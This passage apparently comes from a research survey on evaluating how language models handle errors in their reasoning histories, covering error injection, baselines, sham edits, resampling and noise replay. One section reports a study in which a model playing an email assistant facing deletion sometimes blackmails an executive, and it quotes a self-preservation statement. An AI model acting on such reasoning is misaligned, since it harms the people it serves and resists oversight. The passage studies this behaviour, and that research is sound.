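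They describe no separate check that the model made the error they asked for. If a share m of the "flawed" traces contains no error and has no effect, an experiment measures only (1 − m) of the true effect. Lanham and colleagues estimated that their mistake-writing model was at least 80% accurate. At 80%, a true drop of 20 points could appear as 16.

### One mistake, applied consistently

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o much tighter instructions for putting mistakes into reasoning text. They studied models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. The prompt allows exactly one mistake, about an attribute such as colour, a relation such as position, or the logic of the conclusion. GPT-4o must change every mention consistently and leave the rest of the wording as it was. The prompt explicitly forbids text in which a cart is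 green in one place and black in another.

On V* Bench, a test about small details in large pictures, these edits lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points for the model DeepEyes and by 8 for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the zoomed-in image with the wrong part of the picture lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for either model. The text influenced the answers more than the images did.

It is less clear that the models were following a chain of flawed reasoning. The prompt requires the wrong value to come from the answer options, so the edited text often names a wrong answer, and the model may just copy it. The zoomed-in image also still shows the true colour, so the text is consistent with itself but not with the rest of the context, as with a misread value when the dictionary is still in the prompt.

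The instructions are also written as if the original reasoning was right. Before any edit, DeepEyes got 11% of the V* questions wrong, and 29% of those in a harder set with very large images. Some wrong answers became right after an edit, and the reported drops are net of these cases. Restricting the test to traces that began with correct reasoning would give a cleaner measure. Liu and colleagues found good agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators on whether image regions supported an answer, but that was a separate task, so the agreement does not measure the quality of the injected mistakes.

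### Checking the mistakes

The most careful checks come from *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people notice flaws in a model's moral reasoning about pictures. The study started with chains in which both a model and human annotators had found no errors. An editing procedure then chose a sentence that mattered for the verdict and removed it, negated it, or added an invented detail. A judge model checked that the chain now contained the intended error and no other kind, and the procedure tried again if the check failed.

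Two annotators then reviewed 120 of the altered chains. They found that 95.8% contained the intended error, 3.3% contained an unintended second error, and 97.5% remained coherent. Contradiction edits were the most likely to introduce a second error, usually a borderline omission. An automatic measure of reasoning quality also detected missing steps in these edits about as strongly as inconsistencies.

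The judge itself was less dependable. Park and colleagues tried three prompts on chains whose errors they already knew:

| Judge's prompt | False alarms on clean chains | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only whether there is an error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also tells the judge to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

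A judge with these weaknesses can bias the experiment even when every trace that passes is valid. If the judge misses a subtle error, the procedure discards that edit and tries again until the judge detects one. The remaining errors are therefore ones that a model can detect, and a tested model will probably recover from them more often than from the discarded errors. A program that checks arithmetic doesn't have this bias, because it detects small errors as reliably as large ones.

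People can check every trace if the set is small. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used 42 altered traces, each checked by hand to confirm that it contained exactly one intended error. On one of the study's three question sets, only two of the six reasoning formats were given errors, because those two allowed a clean factual edit without changing the source material. Hand-checking at that scale can validate a sample of a larger experiment, but it can't supply the thousands of histories a factorial design needs.

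## What counts as an error-free history

To measure the effect of an error, an evaluator also needs a history without one. This is simple when the history contains only answers, because the evaluator can write the true total in every turn. It is harder when the history includes reasoning, because a trace can contain mistakes and still end with the right answer.

### Mistakes behind a correct answer

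Suppose a model misreads *alarm* as 89 and *coach* as −32. The correct values are 88 and −31, but the sum is 57 either way, so the trace passes a check of the answer even though both lookups are wrong. The mistakes can still cause errors later if the model copies one misread value without the other.

Sinha and colleagues mention cancelling errors as one reason why even their zero-error condition is problematic once it includes reasoning. In their example, the evaluator replaces the answer of such a trace with the correct one. But if the errors cancel, the answer is already correct and needs no replacing. The problem arises when an error is left uncancelled. For example, if the model misreads only *alarm*, its trace ends in 58, and an evaluator who corrects the answer to 57 makes the baseline contradictory too.

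A model can also make a mistake and then silently correct it. A trace might give *alarm* as 98 and then calculate 88 − 31 = 57. This resembles the silent recoveries described earlier, except that nobody injected the mistake. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, call it a restoration error. They had five non-thinking models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solve standard problems, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search the correct responses for silent corrections. It found them in at most 0.12% of correct responses to GSM8K word problems and 0.44% to 2.07% of correct responses to the harder MATH problems.

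These rates are low, but Arcuschin and colleagues consider them a lower bound, because their method can't find every error. The count also leaves out mistakes in steps that the answer doesn't use. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized some of the answers, which would explain how a faulty derivation could end in the right number.

Even a low error rate matters in a long history. If each of 99 earlier traces independently has a 2% chance of containing a hidden mistake, a history contains about two flawed traces on average, and only 14% of histories contain none. If the chance is 0.1% per trace, 91% of histories contain none.

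### How common hidden mistakes are

The rate is much higher on difficult problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set chosen to be hard for current models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error in the reasoning.

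The 16% figure is rough because experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. Physicists reviewed most of the solutions, and two language models reviewed all of them in a separate debate. In 79% of cases, the two reviews agreed on whether there was an error. When both identified a faulty step, it was the same step only 51% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, including those over 16 of the 24 hidden errors.

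Giving a model the correct answer does not make it better at finding errors in a solution whose final answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for mistakes with and without the correct answer. When the solution's final answer was wrong, having the correct one raised the share of flawed solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right, the share fell by 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The answer key may also be wrong. Of 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

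Programs can check some of the reasoning. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an arithmetic checker flagged 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from five models that got nearly every answer right. But a solution that misstates a rule and still calculates correctly passes every automatic check. A program can check every step of the running sum, but for word problems an evaluator may have to read the traces.

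### Which mistakes should disqualify a trace?

Thinking models try out ideas and abandon them, so their traces contain many false statements that don't affect the answer. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), about 80% of the erroneous steps in such traces have no connection to the final answer. Another 6% contribute to a correct answer, and 14% lead to a wrong one.

Some mistakes are also minor. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models reviewed solutions by Nemotron 3 Super to competition mathematics problems. Among solutions with a correct answer, the panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per solution, including 0.17 that it considered fatal. At least 83% of these solutions therefore had no defect that the panel considered fatal, but an evaluator who rejected every trace with a defect might discard a large share of them.

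Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim in a trace as an error even if it is later corrected, but they don't count trying an approach and dropping it. A trace that gives *alarm* as 98 and then corrects it to 88 is therefore flawed. This rule is reasonable for judging a solution, but it could distort a baseline. Rejecting all such traces removes examples of the model catching its own mistakes, and a model that imitates its history may then check itself less. In a recovery experiment, it would be better to keep openly corrected mistakes and make them equally common in both histories.

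### Four possible baselines

An evaluator who has decided what counts as an error can still build the baseline in several ways:

| Baseline | What it preserves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace, untouched | The model's wording, length and habits of checking | It may hide mistakes, and only the flawed history has been edited |
| The model's own trace, repaired | Most of the wording | The repair may leave a contradiction |
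| A trace written by a program | A template shared with the flawed history, with every step known to be correct | The model might never write such text |
| A paraphrase of a correct trace | The steps and their order | The tone changes, and often the length |

Repairing a trace takes more than changing a number. If the model wrote "*alarm* is 98, wait, it's 88" and the evaluator changes 98 to 88, the "wait" remains even though there is no longer an error to correct.

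The best error-free history depends on how the evaluator made the flawed one. If a program wrote the flawed traces, the same program should write the correct ones. If a second model inserted a faulty sentence into the tested model's trace, the second model should also write a correct sentence for the baseline, because the untouched original differs from the flawed version in who wrote that sentence as well as in whether it is right.

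### Keeping only the problems a model solves

Many experiments start from traces that reached the right answer, so that any later failure seems to come from the injected error. But a model may have solved a problem by luck and fail on a second attempt even without an injected error. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If the evaluator keeps only the problems it solved on one attempt, the model would solve about 76% of them on a second attempt. An evaluator who assumed a baseline of 100% would wrongly blame the injected error for the 24-point drop.

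To avoid this, the evaluator can cut the untouched trace at the same point and let the model resume. Accuracy may be close to that of a new attempt if the cut is early, but will usually be closer to 100% if it is late, because most of the work is already in the trace.

The selection also favours easy problems. A model that can solve a problem without help can often recover from a bad step by solving the problem again, so a high recovery rate on such problems is weak evidence that it would recover on harder ones.

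### Seven edits to correct reasoning

The largest comparison of harmful and harmless edits is *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The researchers tested nine open-weight thinking models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 problems in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic, all of which every model had solved. The weakest model therefore limited the difficulty of the problems used to test the strongest.

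They cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, deleted the rest, and made one of seven edits:

- a correct next step written by another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace up to the cut
- random characters inserted into the last step until they made up a third of it
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the last step
- a wrong next step
- a false mathematical statement
- the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic

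The model that wrote the trace then continued it eight times. A problem counted as a success if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations.

The models generally recovered well. Even after five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B each got 99% of the logic answers right. Accuracy for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five.

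The harmless paraphrase often did more damage than a wrong step. These are the success rates on the mathematics problems for edits at the 10% mark:

| Model | Correct step added | Wrong step added | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 86.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 99.1% | 80.4% |
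| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 91.9% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

On average, a wrong step lowered success by 0.6 percentage points compared with a correct step by the same outside model. The paraphrase lowered it by an average of 9.5 points, with drops of 6 to 19 points for six models and less than one point for the other three.

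The researchers say the paraphrase lowered success rates more consistently than any other edit, but other edits sometimes lowered them further. Inserting the opening of an unrelated chain of thought at the 10% mark lowered EXAONE-Deep-32B's success rate to 49%, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph at the 90% mark lowered QwQ-32B's to 76.5%.

The tiny effect of the wrong steps should be interpreted with caution, because some of those steps may have been correct. In the published example, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The step labeled wrong says that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true. If many of the steps labeled wrong were like this, the models had fewer actual errors to recover from.

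### Why a paraphrase did harm

The researchers attribute the damage to a loss of doubt. A classifier counted sentences suggesting that the earlier reasoning contained a mistake or something irrelevant, such as "Wait, actually, is that correct?" Such sentences made up 15.3% of the untouched traces, but only 6.8% of the paraphrased text. The figure was 7.6% in the 20 sentences that the models wrote after the paraphrased text, so they apparently continued in its more confident style.

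For example, in the original trace for the same two-digit problem, the model writes that "maybe there's a simpler way" and ends with "Let me see," leaving the question open. The paraphrase has nearly the same mathematics, but in it the model has already decided to use the simpler way.

Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter after the paraphrase. Shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, though, because QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter while its success rate hardly changed. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote traces more than four times as long as the originals after the paraphrase, but the increase was even larger after each of the other six edits. Something common to all the edits, perhaps the cut and restart, probably caused most of this model's extra length.

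The paraphrases may also have lost information, but GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so this probably accounts for only part of the 15 to 19 points that four of the models lost. The paraphrase changed more text than the other edits, since it rewrote everything before the cut. But it lowered success rates the most at the 10% mark, where it had the least to rewrite. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B succeeded 81% of the time there and 97% at the 90% mark. After an early edit, a model still has most of its reasoning to do in the new style.

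Adding "Wait" after the edits partly tests the doubt explanation. On the logic problems, it raised success by 3 points on average after an early paraphrase, compared with 0.6 points after a correct added step, which fits the idea that the paraphrase had removed something useful. But it also raised success by about 20 points after the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, so it can help for reasons that have nothing to do with paraphrasing.

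### Adding a sham edit

These results show why an untouched trace is not a sufficient baseline. If an evaluator has another model rewrite a trace with a mistake in it, the rewriting may do more harm than the mistake. A sham edit is a change of the same kind that adds no error. It lets the evaluator split the total effect into two parts:

A(untouched) − A(flawed) = [A(untouched) − A(sham)] + [A(sham) − A(flawed)]

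Here A is accuracy after each kind of history. The first bracket measures the effect of editing, and the second measures the effect of the error. All three versions should come from the same original trace and be cut at the same point. The sham should match the flawed version in author, length and amount of text changed.

In the seven-edit experiment, the correct and wrong added steps come close to such a pair, because the same outside model wrote both at the same point. They aren't perfectly matched, since the researchers used a different prompt for each kind of step and sampled the wrong steps with more randomness. A paraphrase is the right sham for an edit that rewrites the whole trace, but a poor one for a change to a single number.

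### When the history must match the world

When an agent acts through software, even a carefully matched history can be a wrong baseline, because correcting the record doesn't undo the agent's mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* measured the effect of this mismatch between the record and the state of the software.

In AgentCE-Bench, an agent looks up values with tools and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers saved 319 tasks about two-thirds of the way through, each after an agent had entered a wrong value. They then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over with one of four histories and up to 24 more steps. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end. The grid contained the same wrong value in all four conditions:

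| History | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error | 50.1% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Original, plus a neutral note of the same length | 50.6% |

Cleaning the history lowered the score by 6.4 points, even though it gave the model the correct value. Only 2.3 points of the loss came from the corrected entry, which the model may have treated as finished and left alone. The other 4.1 points came from other entries, and the researchers have no explanation for them.

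The truthful note raised the score by 15.2 points compared with the neutral one. This doesn't prove that the note's truthfulness caused the gain, because the note differs from the rewritten history in its apparent author and position, and it leaves the original error visible. Giving the correct value seems to matter most, since a note in a separate run that flagged the wrong entry without correcting it had no clear effect.

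The researchers also repeated the comparison with the grid repaired. Cleaning the history lowered the score by 5.5 points when the grid still held the error, and by 1.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the grid was repaired. Their combined figures put a clean history with a correct grid about 1.4 points above a flawed history with a flawed grid. An evaluator who cleaned only the history would have seen the score fall by 5.5 points and might have concluded that an agent does better with the error in its history.

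A second experiment used AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied whether the history reported success or failure and, separately, whether the change was actually in the database. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from 65 such points, twice in each condition, for a total of 1,040 runs. These are the shares of tasks they completed:

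| History reports | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Reporting success lowered completion by 17 points when the change was missing and raised it by 10 when the change was present. A false report of failure can make an agent repeat its work. When the original step had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. The wording may have contributed, because only the failure message said explicitly that no data had changed.

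Seven of the eight models the researchers tested showed the same dependence on whether the report matched the database, though the evidence for GPT-5 was weaker. The eighth, GPT-4o mini, showed no clear effect.

These experiments also show that a sham edit can itself affect performance. The neutral note made no clear difference in AgentCE-Bench, but a similar note in AppWorld raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by 6.7 points. An evaluator therefore needs both the untouched history and the sham-edited one.

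The AppWorld design can be adapted to give the running sum an unusually close baseline, with the dictionary taking the place of the database. Suppose the trace in turn one gives *alarm* as 98 and reaches a total of 67. The evaluator can change the value of *alarm* in the dictionary from 88 to 98 instead of correcting the trace. The history is then correct without any change to its text, and the two conditions differ only in one number in the prompt. This works for lookup errors as long as the tested turn doesn't use *alarm* and every earlier trace that uses it gives its value as 98. It doesn't work for addition errors, because changing the dictionary can't make 88 − 31 equal 67.

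## Collecting errors the model makes itself

A program or a second model may insert a mistake that the tested model would never make. To avoid this, an evaluator can sample many replies from the tested model and keep the ones that contain mistakes. These errors are realistic, but they take more work to collect, and the evaluator has less control over which errors turn up and on which questions.

### What makes text on-policy

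After a context x, a model gives a passage y the probability

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

with one factor for each token. No fixed cut-off on this number separates on-policy from off-policy text, because every long passage is improbable. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 80%, the whole passage has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even though it may be typical of the model. It makes more sense to ask whether the passage would stand out among others sampled from the same point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, judge text by its context in a similar way, so even a sentence that the same model wrote in a different trace counts as off-policy.

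Sampling settings also affect which errors appear. Many programs sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some total, such as 95%. If the model gives 57 a probability of 99%, that set contains only 57, and the program will never produce 67 at that point. An evaluator using this setting collects errors only from points where the model was unsure.

### Cutting a trace and sampling again

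In resampling, the evaluator cuts a trace at some point, has the model continue from there many times, and keeps the continuations with the desired property. In the running sum, the evaluator could cut the trace after "88 − 31 =", sample 1,000 continuations and keep those with a wrong result. If the model writes 67 three times as often as 47, the collection will contain about three times as many 67s as 47s.

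Where to cut a failed trace depends on the purpose. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes cutting failed traces at an intermediate step and keeping the continuations that reach the right answer as training examples of recovery. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead cuts after the last valid part of a failed trace, and counts the failure as "locally recoverable" if at least one new continuation succeeds. That label depends on the number of attempts. If 1% of continuations succeed, the failure has a 10% chance of counting as recoverable with ten attempts and a 63% chance with 100.

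Cutting the trace before the mistake also helps with error injection, because the same beginning can then lead to both a flawed continuation and a sound one. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* cuts just after the first error, which suits a test of recovery but provides no error-free continuation to pair with the flawed one.

### Resampled sentences against inserted ones

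Macar and colleagues tested whether on-policy text affects a model differently from off-policy text. In their main scenario, a thinking model plays Alex, an email assistant that its company will wipe at 5 pm. The emails reveal that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair, and the model sometimes threatens to expose him. In a related scenario, the model reports him to others.

The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled candidate sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

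The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

The immediate effects differed much less. This table shows how often the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan afterwards. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but carried on as before.

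| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
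| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences led to a new plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others. The final outcomes differed much more, perhaps partly because a new plan isn't necessarily a better one. In one example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" made the model stop thinking about the executive's passcode and consider telling others about his affair. The table counts this as a change of plan, although the change does nothing to prevent harm.

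On mathematics problems, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and changed its plan most often after handwritten ones. Resampled sentences still had the highest average score for local effect, 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Given these mixed results, the large advantage in the blackmail scenario may not carry over to arithmetic.

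Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more relevant to the preceding text. "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, while "But I'm not sure" could follow almost anything. Sentences written by an agent with access to token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones. The researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability, but a difference in relevance would produce the same result. Paraphrasing the resampled sentences in another model's style would help separate the two explanations.

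### When a removed idea returns

Resampling can also remove a sentence from a trace, but the model may express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and sample a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut before the new sentence and repeat.
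4. Count the rounds until no sufficiently similar sentence appears.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience and disappeared after about one to four rounds. The researchers then looked only at continuations in which the idea never came back. Removing self-preservation statements this way hardly changed how often each outcome occurred, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

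The method partly guarantees the result for plans, because a trace that never again mentions a plan to threaten someone will rarely end in a threat, whatever caused the plan. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because selecting traces this way should have made an effect easier to find.

Resampling to make an error-free baseline has the same problem. If the original trace misreads *alarm* as 98 instead of 88, a new continuation may read it correctly at first and misread it two lines later. A program should check for this by comparing the numbers, because "*alarm* is 88" and "*alarm* is 98" are too close in meaning for a similarity check to separate them reliably.

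### What a history with five errors costs

Suppose a model gets 1% of turns wrong, whatever its history contains. An evaluator wants a ten-turn history in which five specified turns are wrong and the other five are right. The probability that one complete run fits is

0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 1 in 10 billion. Accepting errors in any five of the ten turns multiplies this by 252, but that is still only about 1 in 42 million.

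Sampling turn by turn takes far fewer attempts. The evaluator resamples the first turn until it is right or wrong as intended, keeps it in the history, and moves on to the second. A wrong turn takes 100 attempts on average and a right one barely more than one, so the whole history takes about 505 attempts. Generating 100 such histories takes about 10 million tokens with 200-token traces and about 500 million with 10,000-token traces.

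Collecting errors this way takes more attempts as models improve. A model that errs once in 10,000 turns needs about 50,000 attempts to produce the same history. If the model self-conditions, though, the later errors take fewer attempts than the first.

### Why the two procedures collect different histories

Turn-by-turn sampling is faster, but it also changes which histories the evaluator gets. Suppose the evaluator wants histories in which both turns are wrong. Half of the wrong replies in turn one are simple slips in a clear trace, and the other half come from a confused trace. The model gets turn two wrong 1% of the time after a slip and 9% of the time after a confused trace.

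If the evaluator samples complete runs and keeps those with two errors, confused traces outnumber slips by nine to one. If the evaluator instead chooses a wrong turn one and keeps it while sampling turn two, half of the histories begin with a slip, because the evaluator resamples turn two until it is also wrong, however many tries that takes.

In general, selecting complete runs favours early turns that make the later errors likely. An evaluator can convert a turn-by-turn collection into the other distribution by giving each history the weight

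w = P(turn 1 as wanted) × P(turn 2 as wanted | turn 1) × …

and can estimate each factor from the share of a fixed batch of replies that come out as wanted.

Complete runs show what histories with these errors look like when they arise naturally. Turn-by-turn histories seem better for measuring self-conditioning, because collecting complete runs favors histories in which one error led to another. But neither method removes the selection that occurs when the first error appears.

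### Errors gather on hard questions

Natural errors cluster on hard questions. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 1% error rate, and half are hard, with a 20% error rate, and earlier errors have no effect on later answers. About 95% of the errors will come from hard questions. If each question has a follow-up of the same difficulty, the model will get 19% of follow-ups wrong after an error and 9.5% after a correct answer. An earlier mistake appears to double the error rate, although difficulty explains the whole difference.

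Task difficulty can also change how much harm an error does. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* changed a number in Gemma-2-9B's reasoning on questions the model had originally answered correctly. This led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on primary-school word problems and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. The paper attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. That split understates the effect of the kind of edit on some tasks, because edits in words, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, led to errors in only 19% to 24% of continuations on multi-step arithmetic and two similar tasks.

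An evaluator who compares natural errors on hard questions with artificial errors on easy ones may attribute an effect to the origin of the errors when the questions caused it.

### Questions with right and wrong attempts

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing a model's accuracy on the same questions with and without a wrong draft. For each of eight tasks, they chose the three open-weight models that did best without a draft and used their answers as the drafts. They kept only questions to which these models had given at least two right and two wrong answers, so every question was hard enough to produce natural errors but still solvable.

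The researchers sampled 16 answers per question. The table shows accuracy for three of the 11 models, first without a draft and then with one wrong draft. They tested GPT-5 only on the first four tasks, which are mathematics competitions.

| Task | Questions kept | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10 | 89%, 88% | 52%, 18% | 84%, 68% |
| AIME 2025 | 13 | 88%, 82% | 52%, 19% | 78%, 62% |
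| HMMT 2024 | 16 | 77%, 78% | 40%, 13% | 62%, 52% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21 | 91%, 85% | 59%, 21% | 80%, 65% |
| GPQA (science) | 132 | not tested | 47%, 17% | 67%, 49% |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 569 | not tested | 59%, 23% | 67%, 33% |
| CRUXEval-I (code) | 211 | not tested | 61%, 42% | 77%, 54% |
| Game of 24 | 653 | not tested | 78%, 42% | 80%, 57% |

The questions are the same in both conditions, so differences in difficulty can't explain these drops. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points, but the competition sets contain only 10 to 21 questions each, which allows at best a rough estimate of its robustness. A few small models did slightly better with a wrong draft on HMMT 2024, where their accuracy was low to begin with.

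These errors are natural, but often not the tested model's own. Nemotron-32B was one of the three models that supplied drafts on every task, while GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B never supplied any. GPT-OSS-20B, which had some of the largest drops, was therefore always reading other models' mistakes. Its own drafts don't seem harmless either, because its accuracy gradually declined in a separate experiment where it repeatedly revised its own answers. But that experiment mixed right and wrong drafts, so it can't isolate the effect of errors.

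To save space, the researchers also removed the thinking from the drafts and put only the finished solution in the prompt. The drops therefore don't show what happens when a model continues a flawed trace.

A prompt without a draft isn't a fully matched baseline either. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the code questions was 89% without a draft and 81% with a wrong one, but it fell to 55% when the researchers put the question at the start of the prompt and the draft in the middle. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, but they aren't a neutral comparison because they supply the answer.

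Even on questions the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, the incorrect attempts may come from more confused traces. Sampling a correct and an incorrect continuation from the last correct step of the same trace would largely remove this difference, because everything before the error would be identical.

### The same task with a clean history

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler form of pairing. Each open-weight model ran chains of up to eight tool calls, where a call could depend on earlier results. It ran the same chains with a correct history and with its own history, including any mistakes it had made.

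On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of steps right when given the correct history and 18% when given its own. It made 21 errors at the first step in both conditions, because the prompts were still identical. After that, errors stayed at around 20 per step with the correct history but rose to 40 with its own history, so the growing length of the history can't explain the gap.

Most of the gap came from earlier errors carried forward. Noorain and colleagues compared each call with a single correct sequence. A model couldn't return to that sequence after a mistake because the tools' constants were hidden from it, so none of the 869 steps after an error counted as correct. When they instead judged each step by the value the model actually had, steps after an error were 15% less likely to be right than steps with a clean history for Llama 3.1 8B, and 32% less likely for ALLaM-2-7B.

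These smaller figures no longer come from a paired comparison. Steps after an error tend to come later in the chain, and they come only from chains where the model has already failed, so difficulty could still explain some of the remaining difference.

### Replaying the sampling noise

Even two continuations from the same point can differ by chance. A method known as Gumbel-max sampling can reduce this difference by reusing the randomness. For each possible token v, the program adds a random number u(v), drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total:

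token = argmax over v of [log p(v) + u(v)].

This gives each token exactly its usual probability. But once the program has stored the random numbers, it can change the history, recompute the probabilities and reuse the same numbers.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing "So" next and a 40% chance of writing "Wait", and the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.3. Adding these to the log probabilities gives −0.01 and −0.62, so the program picks "So". If an error in the history lowers the probability of "So" to 50%, the replay still picks "So". It switches to "Wait" only when that probability falls below about 45%.

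Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied this to a story about a Captain Lyra. When they renamed her Maeve and replayed the noise, the next part of the story stayed the same, while an ordinary new sample diverged after a few words. The replayed story also changed later on, and Maeve is reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra ends up alone. In a larger test on replies from two models with 8 billion parameters, replayed text was closer to the original than newly sampled text.

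An evaluator could use the method to build a flawed history by changing 88 to 98 in a trace, replaying the noise and letting the model write the rest. The model might carry the error forward and otherwise keep nearly the same wording, so that the flawed trace closely matches the error-free one. It might also correct the error. In either case, the 98 would still be off-policy unless the model had produced it.

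The method could also make the final comparison more precise. If accuracy is 90% after a sound history and 80% after a flawed one, the difference estimated from 100 independent runs with each history has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error would be 3 points if shared noise made every run that fails after the sound history also fail after the flawed one. The gain would be smaller in long traces, because the noise stops matching once the texts diverge.

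In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) infer noise that could have produced an existing text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes using recovered noise to rewrite student work for a different target score while keeping it similar to the original. An evaluator might adapt this by asking for a solution with a mistake, but the model would not necessarily produce that text unprompted.

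The close match has a drawback because, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, replaying noise inferred from a text always favours the tokens already in it. Suppose an error lowers the probability of "So" from 60% to 40%. Among traces that originally contained "So", the replay keeps it in 67% of cases, not 40%. Across all original traces, including those with "Wait", "So" still appears in 40% of replays. But evaluators often start only from selected traces, such as confident and correct ones, and the replays would then express doubt less often than the model really does after an error.

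There is also no unique answer to what the model "would have written". Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues both note that different sampling mechanisms can give the same probabilities but produce different counterfactual texts. The choice of mechanism matters when an evaluator uses replay to write the flawed history, because it helps determine the text the model is tested on. If the evaluator uses shared noise only to estimate the average difference between two fixed histories, the choice doesn't affect the average being estimated, which depends only on the probabilities.

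## Whether artificial errors can stand in for natural ones

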